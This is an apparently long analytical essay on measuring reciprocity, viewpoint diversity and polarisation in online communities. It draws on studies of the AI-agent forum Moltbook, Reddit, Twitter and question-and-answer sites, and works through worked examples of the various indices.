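| Eziz | First week | Each has replied to the other in the same thread | 1.0% |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | Each has commented directly on a post by the other | 1.0% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | Each has interacted with the other | 3.3% |
| Ayan | 61 days | Each has commented on a post by the other | 2.7% |

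Most of the gap in the table probably comes from the different definitions rather than from a collapse after the first few days. Ayan found that weekly reciprocity stayed near 2.7 per cent throughout a period that began with the days Holtz studied. If only comments on posts count, Ana's reply to Ben's comment in the water-filter thread is excluded, and reciprocity there drops from 0.5 to zero.

Eziz's figure is also a share of pairs instead of arrows. Of 162,430 pairs, 1,621 had replied to each other. Counting arrows, as the others do, would give about 2 per cent. In the forum of 100 people, counting pairs instead of arrows would lower the figure from 40 per cent to 25.

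Measured reciprocity also depends on the length of the period. Price and colleagues found typical values of around half a per cent for single days and 1 per cent for the whole 12 days, because a reply on Monday answered on Tuesday counts only in the longer period. They could also collect only up to 100 comments per post, so some mutual pairs are missing. A yearly series would have to keep the definition, the period and the collection limits fixed.

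Comparison figures for human networks need the same care. Holtz cites reciprocity of 30 to 70 per cent on some human networks. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 30 to 60 per cent on Reddit and 22 per cent on Twitter, but the Twitter figure measures mutual following, which takes only a click from each user and no conversation.

Eziz avoided this problem by applying one method to both kinds of forum. On six subreddits about programming, data science and AI, 36.2 per cent of comments got a reply, compared with 9.6 per cent on Moltbook over roughly the same days. When a Moltbook comment got a reply, the median wait was under five seconds. Eziz warns that the forum's ranking of posts, its moderation or the scheduling of agents could produce the same pattern.

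Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, compared six months of Moltbook with Reddit in the first half of 2008, when Reddit users had just gained the right to create their own communities. They looked at every way replies can connect three accounts. On Moltbook, it was much more common for an account to comment on two others that replied neither to it nor to each other. Chains of replies and mutual exchanges were more common on Reddit. About 23 per cent of Moltbook accounts both posted and commented, against 20 per cent on Reddit, so a lack of accounts in both roles doesn't explain the difference.

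They also measured how varied the content was, using software that turned each post's title into a list of numbers. Titles with similar meanings got similar lists, and the researchers measured the distances between them. Posts within a community were usually more alike on Moltbook than on Reddit. Moltbook's communities were also closer to one another in subject, with an average distance of 0.615 against Reddit's 0.662, and this difference between the forums widened over the six months. The method compares only subjects, so it can't show whether agents discussing the same subject disagreed about it. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from that of the 18 years between the two forums.

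The longest study, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), is more favourable to the agents. It covered eight months and 19.6 million comments, and found that attention to posts fades at about the same rate as on human sites. Of the discussions with at least 25 comments, only 13.2 per cent were completely flat, meaning that every comment replied to the original post. Zerhoudi and colleagues had put the share of flat threads at 85.6 per cent, but they included threads with a single comment, which are always flat. The two results are compatible, and together they show that average depth depends heavily on how many tiny threads a forum has. Even so, the large Moltbook discussions had a median maximum depth of 3 whatever their size, so they grew wider but hardly deeper as more agents joined.

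A few extremely active accounts could produce these patterns by commenting on everything. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) tests this by comparing the forum with random networks in which every account keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing arrows. This test is stricter than the density correction, which treats all accounts alike. Groups of three accounts that included a mutual pair were rarer on Moltbook than in the random networks, so uneven activity alone does not explain the lack of mutual replies.

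### From Moltbook to human communities

Moltbook's agents behave partly as its operators tell them to. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe how an agent fetches a checklist from the forum's server every 30 minutes and follows its steps, which are to look at the feed, perhaps comment or post, and move on. Agents largely ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. When the forum limited what new agents could do, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. In the same study, 91.4 per cent of agents that started a thread never commented in it, whereas on Reddit about 30 to 40 per cent of authors take part in their own threads. If the checklist had told agents to answer everyone who commented on their posts, reciprocity might have been many times higher.

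It is also unclear how many people are behind the agents. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found about 17,000 people controlling 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) linked to agents, nearly all to exactly one agent, and concluded that nobody was running agents in bulk. That conclusion seems too strong, because about 71 per cent of those X accounts had neither a picture nor a description, and one person can open many such accounts. Hou and Ji regard Moltbook as a mixture of human and AI behaviour because people write the agents' prompts and choose their goals.

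Agents in a human community would face different conditions from those on Moltbook. Someone who places AI accounts in a subreddit to sell a product or win an argument has a reason to make them answer every reply, because conversation builds trust. These accounts could easily have higher reciprocity than the human members. Others might post a single link and leave. A moderator therefore can't use Moltbook to predict how much AI participation would change reciprocity in a human forum, or even whether it would raise or lower it. Moltbook is more useful as evidence that millions of comments can accumulate with very little mutual exchange, so counting comments can't replace measuring who answers whom.

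### Better reasoning, or friendship and quarrels?

Holtz used reciprocity to find out whether the agents' activity was social. It is a sensible measure of that, but it may not track good reasoning. Two friends who wish each other good morning form a mutual pair, and so do two enemies who trade insults. On a question-and-answer site, a newcomer may ask how to fix an error, get a correct answer from an expert and leave without replying. The site has worked as it should, but the two don't form a mutual pair. On the Croatian Wikipedia, the administrators blocked their critics, and the editors who remained may well have replied to one another more than before.

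One-way replies can also be relevant to the post. Ayan compared Moltbook comments with the posts they answered, using the same kind of software as Di Ciocco and colleagues. The average similarity was 0.182, against 0.117 for comments and posts paired at random, so the agents were at least roughly on topic. Zerhoudi and colleagues had less encouraging results using software that detects whether one message supports, disputes or rephrases another. They found none of these links in 64.6 per cent of cases and disagreement in only 0.01 per cent.

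These results conflict less than they seem to, because a comment can be on topic without making an argument. For example, a cheerful remark about the importance of clean water adds nothing to a discussion of lead in water. The figure for disagreement is so low that the software, which was trained on human debates, may have missed some of it. The agents may also rarely object to anything, which would fit what many people have noticed about chatbots.

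Thread depth is also an unreliable sign of reasoning. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that as Moltbook conversations went deeper, more of the replies rephrased earlier ones or had no argumentative connection to them. In a long human thread, two people may likewise just be repeating themselves, and a short thread may end because somebody posted the relevant court ruling.

No one seems to have tested whether communities with higher reciprocity reach more accurate conclusions. Researchers could have experts grade the accepted answers on a question-and-answer site, then check whether those answers are right more often when the person who asked and the person who answered replied to each other. The questions would need to be of similar difficulty, because hard questions need more back-and-forth and also attract more wrong answers. Otherwise, mutual replies could look harmful even if they help.

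A researcher could also read a sample of the mutual pairs and count only those in which one person raises an objection or asks for evidence and the other responds to it. If 30 of the 100 mutual pairs in the 100-person forum met this test, the stricter figure would be 60 arrows out of 500, or 0.12 instead of 0.40. This is closer to what Rebekah Tromble's team meant by mutual recognition, but it loses the main advantage of reciprocity, which is that nobody has to read the posts.

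### Giving back to the community

Members of online communities often understand reciprocity differently, as a norm that people who have received help should give some in return, though not necessarily to the person who helped them. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 217 users of sites such as Stack Exchange, Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, and interviews with 11 of them. The respondents rated how much they took part before and after generative AI arrived. The average rating fell from 3.37 to 2.48 for commenting, from 3.78 to 3.18 for asking questions, and from 3.25 to 2.99 for answering them. The fall in commenting matters most here because members of question-and-answer sites usually use comments to ask for clarification and point out mistakes.

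Many interviewees now try a chatbot first and turn to the community for harder questions or to check what the chatbot told them. Pang and colleagues argue that this convenience erodes the habit of "give-and-take". The one moderator they interviewed said that AI "makes finding things faster but makes communities quieter". Around half of the survey's respondents admitted to ignoring posts they suspected were AI-generated. Some of those posts will have come from people, so human members could go without a reply because of suspicion alone.

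This is weak evidence of how large the change has been. The respondents had to remember how active they were years earlier, and the researchers recruited them through forum posts, a survey-exchange site and flyers at their own institution. People who had given up on these communities were less likely to see the invitation, which could make the decline look smaller than it was, but respondents who dislike AI may have exaggerated how active they used to be.

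Even if the norm is weakening as Pang and colleagues describe, the reply network may not show it. Suppose Ana answers Ben's question, Ben answers Carla's, and Carla answers Ana's. Everyone has given and received help, but no two people have answered each other, so $r$ is zero. A more suitable indicator would be the share of people who ask a question and then answer somebody else's within a year. Most question-and-answer sites record the data needed to compute it, but a member who passes off a chatbot's answers as their own would count as giving back.

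Reciprocity can rise as a community loses members. Pang and colleagues report that the number of new questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell from 108,563 in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to 25,566 in December 2024, though they think AI sped up the decline and was not its only cause. The people who leave are probably those with quick questions, whose exchanges tend to be one-way. If half of the 300 one-way arrows in the forum of 100 people disappeared, 350 arrows would remain, 200 of them with a counterpart, and reciprocity would rise from 0.40 to 0.57. A human-only series would show the same increase, since everyone involved is human. Anyone who publishes reciprocity should therefore also publish the number of arrows and the number of active members.

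## What does viewpoint diversity show?

Viewpoint diversity covers how many distinct positions a community voices and how evenly its members hold them. Reciprocity doesn't show whether members ever consider more than one answer, because they can reply to each other constantly and still agree about everything. The argument for tracking viewpoint diversity is that a group in which everyone says the same thing is unlikely to find out that it is wrong.

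Researchers use the word "diversity" for at least four things, which can change independently: topics, wording, positions, and reasons. In the forum where Ana asked whether a cheap water filter removes lead, diversity of topics would rise if members also began to discuss the water's taste and the price of cartridges. Diversity of wording would fall if they all had a chatbot polish their posts. Neither change would affect the range of positions on lead, which are that the filter removes it, that it does so only while the cartridge is new, and that it doesn't. Members who share a position may also have different reasons for it. One may have read a laboratory test, while another distrusts the manufacturer.

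Diversity of positions and reasons matters most for epistemic health and is the hardest to measure. Diversity of reasons matters even when everybody agrees. If the whole forum bases its view on one laboratory test and the test turns out to be faulty, nobody has other grounds for that view.

### Counting positions

Suppose that 70 of the forum's 100 members think the filter works, 20 think it works only while the cartridge is new, and 10 think it doesn't work. The entropy that Aragón and Sáez-Trumper used for the spread of Wikipedia's editors over countries applies here too, with $p_i$ as the share of members who hold position $i$. It comes to 0.80, which means little to most readers. Taking its exponential gives the *effective number of viewpoints*:

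$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

As *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains, $D$ is the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy. A forum split evenly among three positions has a $D$ of 3, and one where everyone agrees has a $D$ of 1. The 70/20/10 split gives 2.2, so that forum is slightly more diverse than one split evenly between two positions.

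A year later, the members have shifted to an 85/10/5 split across the three positions, and the effective number of positions has fallen to 1.7. Then 60 AI accounts join, 20 for each position.

| Forum | Works / only when new / doesn't work | Entropy | Effective number | Rao's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, first year | 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| 100 people, a year later | 85 / 10 / 5 | 0.52 | 1.7 | 0.14 |
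| The same people and 60 AI accounts | 105 / 30 / 25 | 0.88 | 2.4 | 0.32 |

Diversity would appear to rise slightly over the year, from 2.2 to 2.4, if it were measured only across the whole forum. The human-only series would show the loss, because it would stay at 1.7.

Counting the positions would give 3 in every row. The effective number belongs to a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare types, as the mathematician Tom Leinster explains in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020). The version that gives rare positions less weight, $1/\sum p_i^2$, comes to 1.9, 1.4 and 2.0 for the three rows. A yearly series has to use the same measure throughout, although no single measure is the correct one.

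The effective number also ignores how far apart the positions are, a shortcoming that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out for the whole family. "It works" is closer to "it works while the cartridge is new" than to "it doesn't work". Rao's measure, which ecologists use to compare communities of species, includes these distances:

$$Q = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

Rao's measure is the average distance between the positions of two members picked at random. The values in the table use a distance of 0.3 between "works" and "only when new", 0.7 between "only when new" and "doesn't work", and 1 between "works" and "doesn't work". *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) notes that two communities can have the same effective number but different values of Rao's measure. If 20 members thought the filter didn't work and 10 thought it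 worked only when new, the effective number would still be 2.2, but Rao's measure would rise from 0.25 to 0.35.

Someone has to choose the distances between positions, and the resulting scores can be misleading. A forum split evenly over all three positions scores 0.44, while one split evenly between "works" and "doesn't work" scores 0.50. A forum that lost its middle position and split into two opposed camps would therefore appear to have become more diverse.

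### From posts to positions

Researchers have to infer community members' views from their posts, and each step adds errors. Hada, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues (2023) did this in *Beyond Digital “Echo Chambers”* for Twitter conversations about immigration and, as a less political comparison, daylight saving time. A gift from Twitter supported the research, and one co-author, Rebekah Tromble, had led the Leiden team in Twitter's project on conversational health.

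The researchers first collected tweets containing certain keywords, which left out people who discussed the subject in other words. Five students sorted a sample into relevant and irrelevant tweets, then read about 25,600 relevant ones for two kinds of claim. A *diagnostic claim* names a problem, such as that changing the clocks disrupts sleep or that immigrants harm the economy. A *counterclaim* answers such a complaint, for instance by saying that immigrants help the economy. In 85 to 87 per cent of cases, two students working independently agreed on whether a tweet contained a viewpoint.

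Hada and colleagues then trained software on the students' labels and ran it on whole conversations. The software was least accurate on counterclaims. On immigration, 30 per cent of the tweets it labelled as counterclaims were something else, and it missed 26 per cent of the real ones.

Random errors of this kind raise measured diversity instead of averaging out, because most members belong to the majority and so most mistakes move someone from the majority to a minority. If software mislabelled a tenth of the members of the water-filter forum at random, the effective number would be 2.4 in the first year and 2.0 in the second, instead of 2.2 and 1.7. The forum's decline in diversity would therefore look smaller than it was.

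Fixing the list of positions in advance also limits what a researcher can find. With only two kinds of claim, people who dislike the clock change because of sleep are counted with those who dislike it because of road accidents. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the range of claims in text from language models without a fixed list. One model split each text into separate claims, three sentences at a time. Other software grouped two claims together if each implied the other, and the researchers computed the effective number of groups.

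The researchers also checked the individual steps and found that splitting the passages into claims missed roughly one claim for every four passages. In about 14 per cent of the cases they checked, the software left a claim out of a group it belonged in. Such a claim counts as an extra position, so this error also raises the effective number.

Larger samples also contain more rare claims, so a forum that doubles in size can seem to gain viewpoints for that reason alone. Wright and colleagues used the number of claims that appeared only once or twice to estimate how complete each sample was. If 30 of 100 claims appear once, there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that the next claim will be new. They cut the samples down to the same level of completeness before comparing them. A yearly series for a growing or shrinking forum would need the same correction.

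A different problem is that posts listing several positions can inflate measured diversity. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Four-fifths of the 750 answers compared time to a river, yet the effective number of comparisons was 6.2. Most of this variety came from 132 answers that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Without them, the effective number was 1.9. Chatbots often answer a disputed question by listing what different people think, so AI posts in a forum could add several positions that nobody there holds.

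### Spread in embedding space

Many researchers measure how far apart texts are in meaning without extracting positions, as Di Ciocco and colleagues did when comparing Moltbook and Reddit. Software represents each text as a vector called an *embedding*. The usual summary is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts, which is 1 if all the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common. One minus this average is essentially Rao's measure with every text treated as its own position.

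The method takes few resources and needs no list of claims, but, as on Moltbook, it reflects what people discuss more than the positions they take. If a forum that discusses filters started to discuss football too, its spread would increase greatly even if nobody expressed a new opinion on either subject.

Much of the similarity between answers comes from the question alone, according to a reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues. They used answers from a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, which had argued that language models are converging on an "artificial hivemind". Answers to different prompts had a typical similarity of 0.11, while answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues took as a sign of convergence. Some convergence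 remains, since answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often overall as the pairs with different ideas.

It is unknown whether people would have given more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect answers from people online, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

### Representation and Fragmentation

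All the measures so far describe a community as a whole. A forum may contain three positions while some members see only one of them, because each conversation attracts people who agree. To detect this, Hada and colleagues adapted two measures from research on news recommendation.

*Representation* compares one conversation with all conversations on the subject. If $p_i$ is the share of tweets with label $i$ in the conversation and $q_i$ is the share in the whole collection, the difference between them is

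$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Hada and colleagues divided this by the largest value they found, so scores run from 0 to 1. Confusingly, a low score means the conversation is representative.

*Fragmentation* is scored for each person. It starts from a count of the labels on the tweets that the person replied to and on the replies they received. The score is one minus the average similarity between this count and those of the other people in the conversation. If Alice praises daylight saving time and Bob replies with a complaint, Alice has met only the complaint and Bob only the praise, so both score 1, the maximum, even though each has met the opposing view. Everyone in a conversation scores 0 if they all meet every position equally often, or if they all meet only the same one. Fragmentation therefore shows whether people see different things from each other, but shows little about the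 range of positions each person sees.

More than 60 per cent of conversations about immigration had a Representation score of 0.05 or less, compared with just over 20 per cent of those about daylight saving time. Nearly 70 per cent of people in the immigration conversations had a Fragmentation score of 0.05 or less, compared with just over 40 per cent in the daylight saving conversations. Hada and colleagues interpret this as lower diversity on the political topic.

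Conversation length could explain part of the difference. The immigration conversations averaged about 33 tweets and the others about 9, and a short conversation is more likely to differ from the whole collection by chance. The labels are also a problem, because the software classed 78 per cent of the immigration tweets and 87 per cent of the others as irrelevant. Hada and colleagues found similar patterns after excluding these tweets, but nearly half of the remaining ones expressed no viewpoint either.

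Their simplest analysis is more informative. They took only replies where both the reply and the tweet it answered expressed a viewpoint, and counted how often the reply was critical of immigration or of daylight saving time. The middle column below gives the share of critical tweets among all tweets with a viewpoint, calculated from their published totals.

| Topic | All tweets with a viewpoint | Replies to critical tweets | Replies to supportive tweets |
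|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 66% critical | 77% critical | 51% critical |
| Daylight saving time | 57% critical | 62% critical | 38% critical |

Hada and colleagues conclude that anti-immigration views are largely found in echo chambers, while supporters of immigration regularly meet opposition. But both sides received agreeing replies more often than would be expected by chance. Supportive tweets made up 34 per cent of the immigration tweets with a viewpoint, but 49 per cent of the replies to supportive tweets were also supportive. Much of the asymmetry probably arises because critics outnumbered supporters two to one. Deletions and private accounts had also broken up 63 per cent of the immigration conversations, which makes the conclusion less certain.

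### Does AI narrow or widen the range?

Language models repeat each other's arguments far more than people do. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays by people, from 195 New York Times debates, with essays on the same questions by five leading models. The researchers extracted each essay's main argument and supporting reasons, then judged which overlapped. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. Even among essays with the same main argument, 41 per cent of people's supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'.

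Counting the essays for and against each proposal would have missed most of the difference between the models' arguments and people's. On yes-or-no questions, the models supported the proposal in 56 per cent of essays and people did in 50 per cent. When Kim and colleagues asked the models to vary their answers as much as possible, the models' figure fell to 50 per cent, but a typical model still produced only about half of the main arguments that people had made.

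The newspaper's editors invited the human writers and presumably wanted people who disagreed. Ordinary forum members may repeat each other much more, so the gap in a forum could be smaller. Kim and colleagues also stress that they measured variety, not quality.

Wright and colleagues tested 27 models on 155 topics and found that the range of claims in their output had grown over about three years in most model families. GPT-5 had the widest range, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, but this was still below the 3,110 in the top pages of a web search. According to the review *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), the cause of this limited variety that researchers identify most consistently is post-training, the stage at which developers tune a model's behaviour.

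Several comparisons also found less variety in discussions among models than among people, though they used embeddings, so the differences may partly reflect topic rather than viewpoint. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), conversations among models stayed closer to their opening than Reddit discussions of the same questions did, with average distances of 0.367 and 0.507. A Reddit thread that drifted into jokes would also score high on this measure. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had models continue Reddit threads. The average similarity between the models' comments was 0.541, compared with 0.225 for people and 0.321 on Moltbook. Giving each AI account the profile of a different kind of person lowered the models' average to 0.458.

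People who let a model edit their writing may become more alike too. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people revised essays in small and varied ways, while models made larger changes, all in a similar direction. Essays by people who used a model only to look things up were about as varied as essays by people who didn't use one.

The best evidence that AI can widen a discussion comes from *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025). The researchers recruited people in Britain for two experiments, with 1,786 participants in July 2024 and 2,611 that December. Groups of four or five spent 10 minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments compiled from a survey of 66 experts. After 2, 5 and 8 minutes, it picked an argument nobody had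 mentioned and asked whether the group had considered it.

Vuk and colleagues removed the bot's messages and counted the arguments that people made. In the December experiment, groups without the bot made 15.4 different arguments on average. Groups with a bot labelled "AI Moderator" made 16.6, 8 per cent more, and groups with the same bot labelled "Moderator" made 17.4. The difference between the two labels was not statistically significant, so disclosing that the moderator was an AI did not clearly weaken the effect. A bot labelled "AI Participant" had no significant effect on the number of arguments each person made.

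These gains are modest, given that the bot suggested up to three arguments per discussion. The bot drew its suggestions from the same list used for the count, so some participants may simply have replied to the bot. Participants also rated discussions with the AI moderator as less representative of their own and other people's views. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments did not always fit the conversation and that the expert list left out fringe opinions.

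Two other experiments found wider variety in what people wrote after seeing AI text. Chakraborty and colleagues placed 221 students in nine online threads, where they swapped stories about holidays, football and films. The average similarity between the students' posts was 0.40 without AI and about 0.30 with it. Nine threads is a very small sample, and the students covered more topics, which is not the same as holding more positions. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues had more than 800 people come up with creative ideas after seeing examples. Those who saw many examples from ChatGPT produced a more diverse collection of ideas, but not better ones.

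The two sets of results are compatible. In most of the studies that found narrowing, a model wrote or rewrote the text. In the experiments that found widening, people wrote their own text after reading something a model had added, and Vuk and colleagues had designed their bot to look for gaps. A forum whose members paste in chatbot answers is closer to the studies that found narrowing. Someone who runs accounts to sell filters has no reason to have them point out missing arguments.

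The bot experiment also shows a limit of the human-only series. The series would have correctly risen in the groups with the bot, because people there made more arguments, but it would not have shown how many of those arguments they would have thought of without the bot.

### When fewer views are better

In the water-filter forum, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.7 as members came to agree that the filter works. This fall would be good news if a reliable test had shown that the filter works, but a sign of trouble if the test had shown that it doesn't. None of the measures takes account of which position gains members, so a decline in diversity can reflect learning as easily as conformity. A community can also drop a view before anyone has tested it properly.

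A shift towards chatbots' answers can be healthy for the same reason. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, examined 179 questions that were open on Metaculus, a forecasting site, when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The site's forecasts later moved slightly towards those of three language models. They also moved towards the actual outcomes, and once Spiro accounted for this, the models' separate influence was no longer statistically significant. However, the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size he estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters.

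### Many voices, one source

Averaging many people's estimates works well because their errors partly cancel, and they cancel only if people err in different directions. Suppose $N$ people make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two of them have correlation $\rho$. Their average is then as precise as the average of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

fully independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 people are worth fewer than five independent ones. With a correlation of 0.77, they are worth 1.3.

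Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions, and cites values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The figure for the models probably overstates how much bias they share. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 30 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors, since both would be wrong by the same amount on every question.

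*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, so better models will not necessarily be more independent.

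Counting votes helps very little when voters share the same errors. For 98.4 per cent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that combining 15 models on one set of estimation problems did not reduce their bias. If their errors had been independent, combining them would have cut the bias to just over a quarter of its size.

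There is also better evidence that independence predicts accuracy than that the number of viewpoints does. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites research finding that human groups were more accurate when their members' judgements were less correlated, even after controlling for the members' individual accuracy. A forum where 85 per cent of members agree after running their own tests may deserve more trust than one where members are split evenly between three rumours.

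A researcher could estimate independence by tracing the sources that members cite. If 40 posts say that the filter works and link to four web pages that all repeat the manufacturer's press release, the posts share one source, whereas three posts that cite separate laboratory tests have three. The researcher could then compute the effective number of original sources in the same way as for positions. Wikipedia would be a good place to start because its editors are supposed to cite their sources. On most forums, though, people often give no source, and members who privately asked the same chatbot would look independent even though their answers came from one place.

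## Is polarisation a sign of damaged reasoning?

When the water-filter forum lost its middle position and split into two equal camps, Rao's measure of diversity rose. Most people would call the new forum polarised, and many would expect it to reason worse. Polarisation is the division of a community into opposed camps, but camps can be opposed in several ways. Yarchi and colleagues (2021) distinguish three in *Political Polarization on the Digital Sphere*, a study that compares social media platforms over time:

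- *Positional polarisation*: the camps' views are far apart.
- *Interactional polarisation*: the camps have little contact.
- *Affective polarisation*: the camps dislike each other.

Interactional polarisation and hostility can move in opposite directions. If believers and sceptics in the forum tire of each other and stop replying to each other, interactional polarisation rises, but hostile posts may become rarer because the two camps have less contact. More contact can have the reverse effect. For example, 10 per cent of replies within camps and 20 per cent of replies between camps might be hostile. If replies between camps then grow from 10 to 40 per cent of all replies, the hostile share of all replies rises from 11 to 14 per cent. Both changes can happen without anyone changing their view of the filter.

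### Distance between positions

The best-known measure of positional polarisation comes from economics. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed it in 1994, on the idea that antagonism depends both on how alien people find the other groups and on how strongly they identify with their own. Alienation grows with the distance between groups, and identification grows with the size of the group:

$$P = \sum_i \sum_j p_i^{1+\alpha}\, p_j\, |x_i - x_j|$$

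Here $p_i$ is the share of members who hold position $i$, and $x_i$ is where that position lies on a scale. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much the size of a camp matters, and Esteban and Ray's axioms require it to be above 0 and at most about 1.6. At $\alpha = 0$, the index would be the same as Rao's measure.

Suppose the 100 members of the forum each estimate what percentage of the lead the filter removes. The table uses $\alpha = 1$ and treats the percentages as numbers between 0 and 1.

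| Members' estimates | Average distance (Rao's measure) | Esteban–Ray index |
|---|---|---|
| 25 each say 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| 50 say 15%, 50 say 75% | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 90 say 15%, 10 say 75% | 0.108 | 0.054 |

The estimates in the second row are closer together on average than those in the first, yet the Esteban–Ray index is 60 per cent higher because the members now form two large blocs. This makes it a better measure of division than Rao's. But like the diversity measures, the index does not measure which position is right. On the Croatian Wikipedia, it would probably have fallen as the administrators blocked their critics.

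### Contact between camps

Measures of interactional polarisation, like reciprocity, need only a network. One of the most widely used is random-walk controversy, which *Quantifying Controversy in Social Media* (2015) introduced. It estimates how likely a member is to come across the other side's most prominent voices. Software first divides the network into two sides with as few links as possible between them, and picks the members with the most links on each side, often 10, as "influencers". It then starts at a random member and follows random links until it reaches an influencer from either side. After many such walks, the score is

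$$\mathrm{RWC} = p_{AA}\,p_{BB} - p_{AB}\,p_{BA}$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that a walk from side A ends on side B. If 90 per cent of walks from each side end where they began, the score is $0.9^2 - 0.1^2 = 0.8$. If half of them do, it is 0.

*Modularity* compares the number of links inside each side with the number that chance would produce:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{L} - \left(\frac{k_c}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

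$L$ is the number of links, $L_c$ is the number inside side $c$, and $k_c$ is the number of link ends that belong to its members. The 500 arrows in the earlier forum of 100 people link 400 pairs. If 320 of these pairs are within two equally active sides, 80 per cent of links are internal, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, so modularity is 0.30.

Both measures assume that a link is friendly. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) states that a network suits this kind of analysis only if its links stand for something positive, such as friendship or endorsement. Researchers who study Twitter therefore often use retweets. A reply can just as well be an insult, so two camps that argue constantly would look well integrated in a reply network. The software might even find two circles of friends instead of the two camps. Upvotes would be a better record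 of endorsement, but Reddit doesn't publish who cast them.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization with Validated Signed-Network Measures*, deal with this by marking each link as agreement or disagreement. They used 5,555 pairs of comments and replies from r/Brexit, a subreddit about Britain's departure from the European Union, over 30 months. A language model scored how far each reply agreed with the comment, and the researchers built a second version of the network from human labels. Software then divided the members into two camps so as to leave as few *frustrated* links as possible, meaning disagreements inside a camp or agreements between camps. With $F$ frustrated links, $m$ links and $n$ members in one connected network, the simpler of their two indices is

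$$1 - \frac{F}{m - n + 1}$$

The denominator is the number of independent loops in the network, and contradictions can arise only in loops. If Ana, Ben and Carla all disagree with one another, any split into two camps puts at least two of them together, so one link is frustrated and the score is 0. If Ana and Ben agree and both disagree with Carla, the score is 1. Guo and colleagues found that dividing by the number of loops made months with different numbers of members and links easier to compare.

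The score is also 1 if all three agree about everything, because the software can then put them in a single camp with no frustrated links. Anyone who tracks this index should therefore publish the share of disagreements next to it.

### High scores from random networks

Salloum and colleagues tested eight network measures, including random-walk controversy and modularity, on networks with no real camps, and none reliably gave zero. They also randomly rewired the links in 203 real Twitter networks, most of them from the 2019 Finnish parliamentary election, while keeping each user's number of links the same. The British #leadersdebate network had a random-walk controversy of 0.57, and its rewired versions averaged 0.27. The Finnish #translaw network scored 0.68, but its rewired versions scored higher, at 0.74.

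The software that looks for camps causes much of the problem, because it always finds some. If members have only three links each, the software can try many divisions and keep one that happens to cut very few links, whereas almost every division cuts about half the links if members have 50 each. Sparse networks therefore look more polarised than dense ones. In networks with fewer than four links per user, random-walk controversy scores still averaged about 0.45 after rewiring.

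Random-walk controversy also depends on network size. Ten influencers per side make up a large share of a small network, so a walk soon reaches one, often before leaving its own side, which raises the score. In a large network, a walk takes longer to reach an influencer and has more chance to cross to the other side first. Users with a huge number of links also raise the score, because most walks that start near them end at them.

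These effects matter a good deal for a yearly series. If members take their questions to chatbots and post less, the network becomes smaller and sparser, and measured polarisation can rise even if the camps treat each other the same as before. Conversely, Salloum and colleagues point out that an experiment that made people more active could lower random-walk controversy even if it pushed them further apart.

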